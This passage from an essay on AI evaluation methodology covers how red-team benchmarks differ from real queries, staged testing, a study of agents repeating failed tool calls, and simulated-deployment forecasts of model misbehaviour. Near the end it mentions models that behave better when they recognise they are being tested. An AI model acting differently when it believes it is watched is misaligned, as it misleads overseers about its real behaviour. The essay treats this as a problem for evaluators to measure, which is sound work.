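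Some tests hardly resemble deployment. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. On one similarity measure, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. A benchmark that finds no failures therefore gives no assurance about deployment unless someone can justify an assumption linking the two. However, most of the real queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble the rare requests from people who intend harm.

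### From a clean test to a realistic one

A company can reduce these problems by testing in stages, starting with a precise claim. The claim should name the models, the work and what counts as success, as in "Model B will settle more of our orders correctly than model A between January and March." A claim like "Model B reasons better" is too vague to check. The company should also state the expected mix of cases and the assumptions behind the claim, so that it can later tell which of them was wrong.

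The next stage is a clean test with complete and correct records. If a model fails many of these cases, the company knows that noise and other people didn't cause the failures. The cases must be hard enough to reveal differences between the models, unlike those in the eight-box memory test. The company can then add outdated emails, colleagues and vague requests, first one at a time and then in combination, using a factorial design if it has the resources.

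After that, it should run the same comparison in a realistic setting. Gumaan (2026) did this for one effect in *Feedback That Backfires*. When an agent's tool call fails, the software usually adds the call and the error message to the agent's record so that the agent can learn from the mistake. Gumaan tested whether this makes the agent less likely to repeat the call, using one environment that was more controlled and another that was more realistic.

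The controlled environment, ToolShed, is a simulated office with 12 tools for files, contacts, calendars and the like. The more realistic one, CodeRepair, uses existing programming problems and real Python error messages. Both are used to measure how likely a model is to write a particular action before and after its record shows that action failing.

In ToolShed, the failure record made all six models tested *more* likely to repeat the failed call. Among four possible calls, its average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect remained when Gumaan replaced the error message with a note that didn't indicate success or failure. The models therefore repeated the call mainly because it was in the record to be copied, not because they had misunderstood the error message.

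Programs are much longer than tool calls, so Gumaan divided the effect by the length of the action. In both environments, the record multiplied the odds of each token in the failed action by about 2.8. The three models tested on CodeRepair showed the same pattern. This agreement is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the simulated office. But all the models were very small, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models copied less. Gumaan declines to predict whether the effect persists in models many times larger.

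In those tests, Gumaan supplied the failed actions. A further experiment let one model act freely on 24 ToolShed tasks, and this changed the practical conclusion:

| What the agent's software did after a failure | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the failed call in the record | 42% | 31% |
| Also told the model not to repeat it | 58% | 24% |
| Blocked the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% |
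| Deleted the failure from the record | 33% | 80% |

Blocking the failed call greatly reduced repetition but didn't help the agent solve more tasks. One reason is that 18% of the model's actions were ordinary prose where the software expected a tool call, and blocking doesn't fix that. The instruction not to repeat had no clear effect on repetition, yet the agent solved more tasks, for reasons Gumaan could not identify. Deleting the record of the failure worked worst. The model always chose its most likely next word, so when it was returned to the same situation, it made the same call again.

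The effect carried over from the controlled environment to the more realistic one, but removing it did not improve the result users care about. A company that had stopped after the first experiments might have expected blocking to raise its success rate. Gumaan also hasn't tested whether models with a stronger effect in the controlled test get stuck more often when they act freely. Such a test of predictive validity would need free runs with several models.

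### Control that costs no realism

A realistic test can keep some controls without making its cases easier or less natural. Gumaan gave each model the same cases, character for character, and recorded the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, so that anyone could select the same cases again. Wang and colleagues recorded each finished agent and its software, and checked before the final test that neither had changed.

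Exact resets don't make an environment less realistic either, as long as the agent can't use them. One of METR's messiness factors is that an agent can't easily return to the starting state. A task can still have this property if the researcher restores the whole environment between runs, because the factor concerns what the agent can undo during the task. In a copy of the mail-order company's system, for example, the agent can't take back an email it has sent, even though the researcher can restore the database and the inbox before the next model's turn.

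Other kinds of control, such as removing contradictory emails or rewriting vague requests, do make a test less realistic. Automatic scoring can too, because it favours tasks whose results a program can check.

Choosing realistic tasks takes some fieldwork. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) drew its tasks from programmers' descriptions of work they had done that day or the day before, and from common tasks in the usage records of the researchers' own coding product. The researchers gave more weight to work the programmers had done recently. The set is small, with 16 tasks, each run once with a neutral simulated user and once with an irritable one. The scores rely heavily on language-model judges, and the researchers have not yet formally tested how well these judges agree with people. A company whose work is different would have to interview its own staff.

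### Checking a forecast against the field

Even a realistic test may not match deployment, so the last stage is to record a forecast before deployment and compare it with what happens. OpenAI has done this for unwanted behaviour. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays earlier users' conversations and has a new model write the next reply. This shows how often the model misbehaves in situations that users created.

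The full study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), compares forecasts with real rates for 60 combinations of behaviour type and model release. OpenAI made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the real rates. It reports that when a behaviour's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. For these large changes, the simulation was more accurate than assuming the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases, and more accurate than a test with deliberately challenging prompts in all four cases where the study compared them.

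Models were also about as likely to think they were being tested in the replayed conversations as in real use, and more likely to think so in traditional tests. This makes the method less vulnerable to models that behave better when they recognise a test. But it measures how often a model misbehaves in conversation, and it may not be as accurate for a long reasoning task with tools.

OpenAI's researchers also separated two sources of error, which correspond to the two ways reweighting can fail. They first had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own period of use and compared its rates of behaviour with those in deployment. Any difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that didn't respond as the real ones do. They then had it answer conversations from the time of GPT-5.2, as in a real forecast, which added the error from changes in what users asked.

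The mail-order company can do something similar with its own records. Suppose it expected 80% of cases to be clean and forecast that model A would settle 84% of orders correctly. After a month and 500 orders, the actual rate is 73%, a difference too large to be due to chance. If the records show that only 60% of the cases were clean, the formula gives 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 40% = 73%. This result is consistent with the success rates from the test, and the company misjudged only the mix of cases.

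If 80% of the orders really were clean, the model must have done worse on them than in the test. At the tested rate of 95%, clean orders alone would have brought the total to 76%, even if the model had failed every messy one, and the actual total was lower. The company should then look for something that its "clean" test cases left out.

To compare deployment with the test, someone has to judge a random sample of real orders by the same standard. Complaints aren't enough, because customers may not notice or report a mistake. A company that uses automatic scores also has to check that they mean the same thing for each model. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a method that adjusts automatic scores to match more trustworthy labels, then tests whether the same adjustment works for other versions of a system. For one version, called "Unhelpful", the adjusted scores were wrong by 0.31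 on average. In such a case, the method gives no estimate of the version's absolute score until someone has collected new labels for it.
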